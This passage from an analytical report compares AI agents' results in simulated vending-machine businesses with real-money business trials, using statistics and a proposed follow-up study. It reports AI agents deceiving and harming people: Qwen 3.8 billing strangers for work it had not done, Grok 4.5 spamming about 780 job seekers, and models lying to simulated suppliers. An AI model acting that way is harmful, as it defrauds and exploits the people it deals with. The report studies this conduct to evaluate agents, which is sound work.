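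OpenAI's model lost the least, apparently because it bought no advertising. All 15 lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have ranked first. If SnipVote is right that the Claude ventures took in $698, they must have spent about $340 each, nearly four times as much as OpenAI's. Over three days, a ranking by profit mostly favors the agents that spend least. Even Andon's estimate of a good year in Vending-Bench 2 allows about two months for getting started, so 77 hours is a very short time to judge a new company.

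With five ventures each, chance also matters. The 95% interval for the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's average losses runs from about −$100 to +$325, so their order could easily be luck. The interval for OpenAI's lead over Google is roughly $40 to $290, so that lead is more likely to be real.

An independent test had a similar result. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them work for 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for work it had not done, and its invoices made up most or all of a $12,431 total. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, more than the $300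 each had to invest.

The false invoices resemble the lies that several models told suppliers in the simulated shops. This is some evidence that misconduct in a simulation can carry over to dealings with real strangers, though Andon has not described Qwen lying to simulated suppliers.

### Does the simulated ranking hold?

To find out whether Vending-Bench 2 predicts real results, we need models that have run both the simulated business and a real one. There are very few published cases, and most use slightly different versions of a model for the two.

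| Simulated result | Closest real test | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Make Me a Million-Bench | No sales, average loss of $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, $5,422 | Claude Fable 5.2, Make Me a Million-Bench | 11 sales, average loss of $203 |
| Grok 4.5, $3,887 | Grok 4.5, 72 hours with $300 | No revenue |

Astra finished ahead of Fable on money in both the simulation and the real world, but behind it on real-world sales. Two models would finish in the same order half the time by chance. Grok 4.5 is the only exact match, but all seven models in its test had no revenue, so there was no ranking to predict. The office machines might have supplied better data, since six models worked in them, but Andon hasn't published results for each model, and the sites had different customers.

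There is therefore too little data to say whether simulated rank predicts real rank. But a large simulated profit doesn't guarantee a real one. Astra's simulated balance was 31 times its starting money, while its close successor made no real sales.

Short real-world tests would hide even a strong connection. Call a test's reliability *R* the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between models, not from luck. The correlation we can expect to observe is then

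observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*<sub>simulated</sub> × *R*<sub>real</sub>)

If the true correlation between simulated and real results were 0.6, and the reliability were 0.8 for the simulation but only 0.3 for a three-day real business, we would observe a correlation of about 0.29. We would need around 90 models for an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. Longer real trials would help more than more simulated runs, because the real test is much noisier.

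Results don't always carry over between simulations either. Qwen3.7-Max ranked very differently in MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench. In CEO-Bench, built at Princeton, agents run a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke and that a simple set of rules beat nearly all of them. Agents have to infer what customers want from cancellations and complaints, and their spending may take weeks to pay off, which makes the task more like running a new company than stocking a vending machine is.

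Agents can handle some tasks involving real money, though. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude buy and sell goods on behalf of 69 employees, and it completed 186 deals worth about $4,000 with no human intervention. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the marketplace, and participants did not notice that the results differed markedly between them. If users can't tell from experience which agent is better, they have more need of a test that measures the difference.

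### Coding and office work

Most companies that buy agents want them to write software or prepare reports, so a vending score would be more useful if it predicted success at those jobs. Vending, Pokémon and long office projects all require an agent to keep track of what it has done, so performance on them may be related. But the connection may be weak, since Claude Opus 4.8 did badly at vending and well in METR's test.

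Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of capabilities. So even the highest score on that index doesn't yet mean that a model can replace an employee. But the test was not designed to check vending or Pokémon scores, and the overall result doesn't show whether the better vending agents came closer to the standard.

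A study of that question would need a common set of models, each tested in the same harness on a simulated business, a stretch of a Pokémon game and a collection of real tasks. The tasks should take a person several days and come from private projects, so that no model has seen the solutions. Experienced staff would grade the work without knowing which model had produced it. The researchers could then fit

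work quality = *a* + *b* × general index + *c* × game score + error

where the general index leaves out the games. The important number is *c*. If it is close to zero, a vending or Pokémon score tells an employer nothing that the general index doesn't. Without the index in the equation, the general rise in scores over time could produce a link by itself.

The study would need about 48 models to detect a moderate link (a correlation of 0.4 after controlling for the index). The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard already has 63, so most of the vending-machine data exists. For Pokémon, five attempts per model at the first badge would cost about $16,000 in total if every model cost as much as Fable 5 did in Hu's replication. Grading would be the main burden, because 20 tasks for each of 48 models make 960 pieces of work. At an hour each, they would take one expert about half a year.

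The researchers could also test whether resistance to pressure is a separate ability. In half the tasks, a colleague would press the agent to skip a check or accept a forged approval, and in the other half everyone would cooperate. An agent that had dealt only with simulated customers might do well when everyone cooperates but badly under pressure, just as Claudius did badly at the newspaper once the number of people writing to it rose from a handful to 70.
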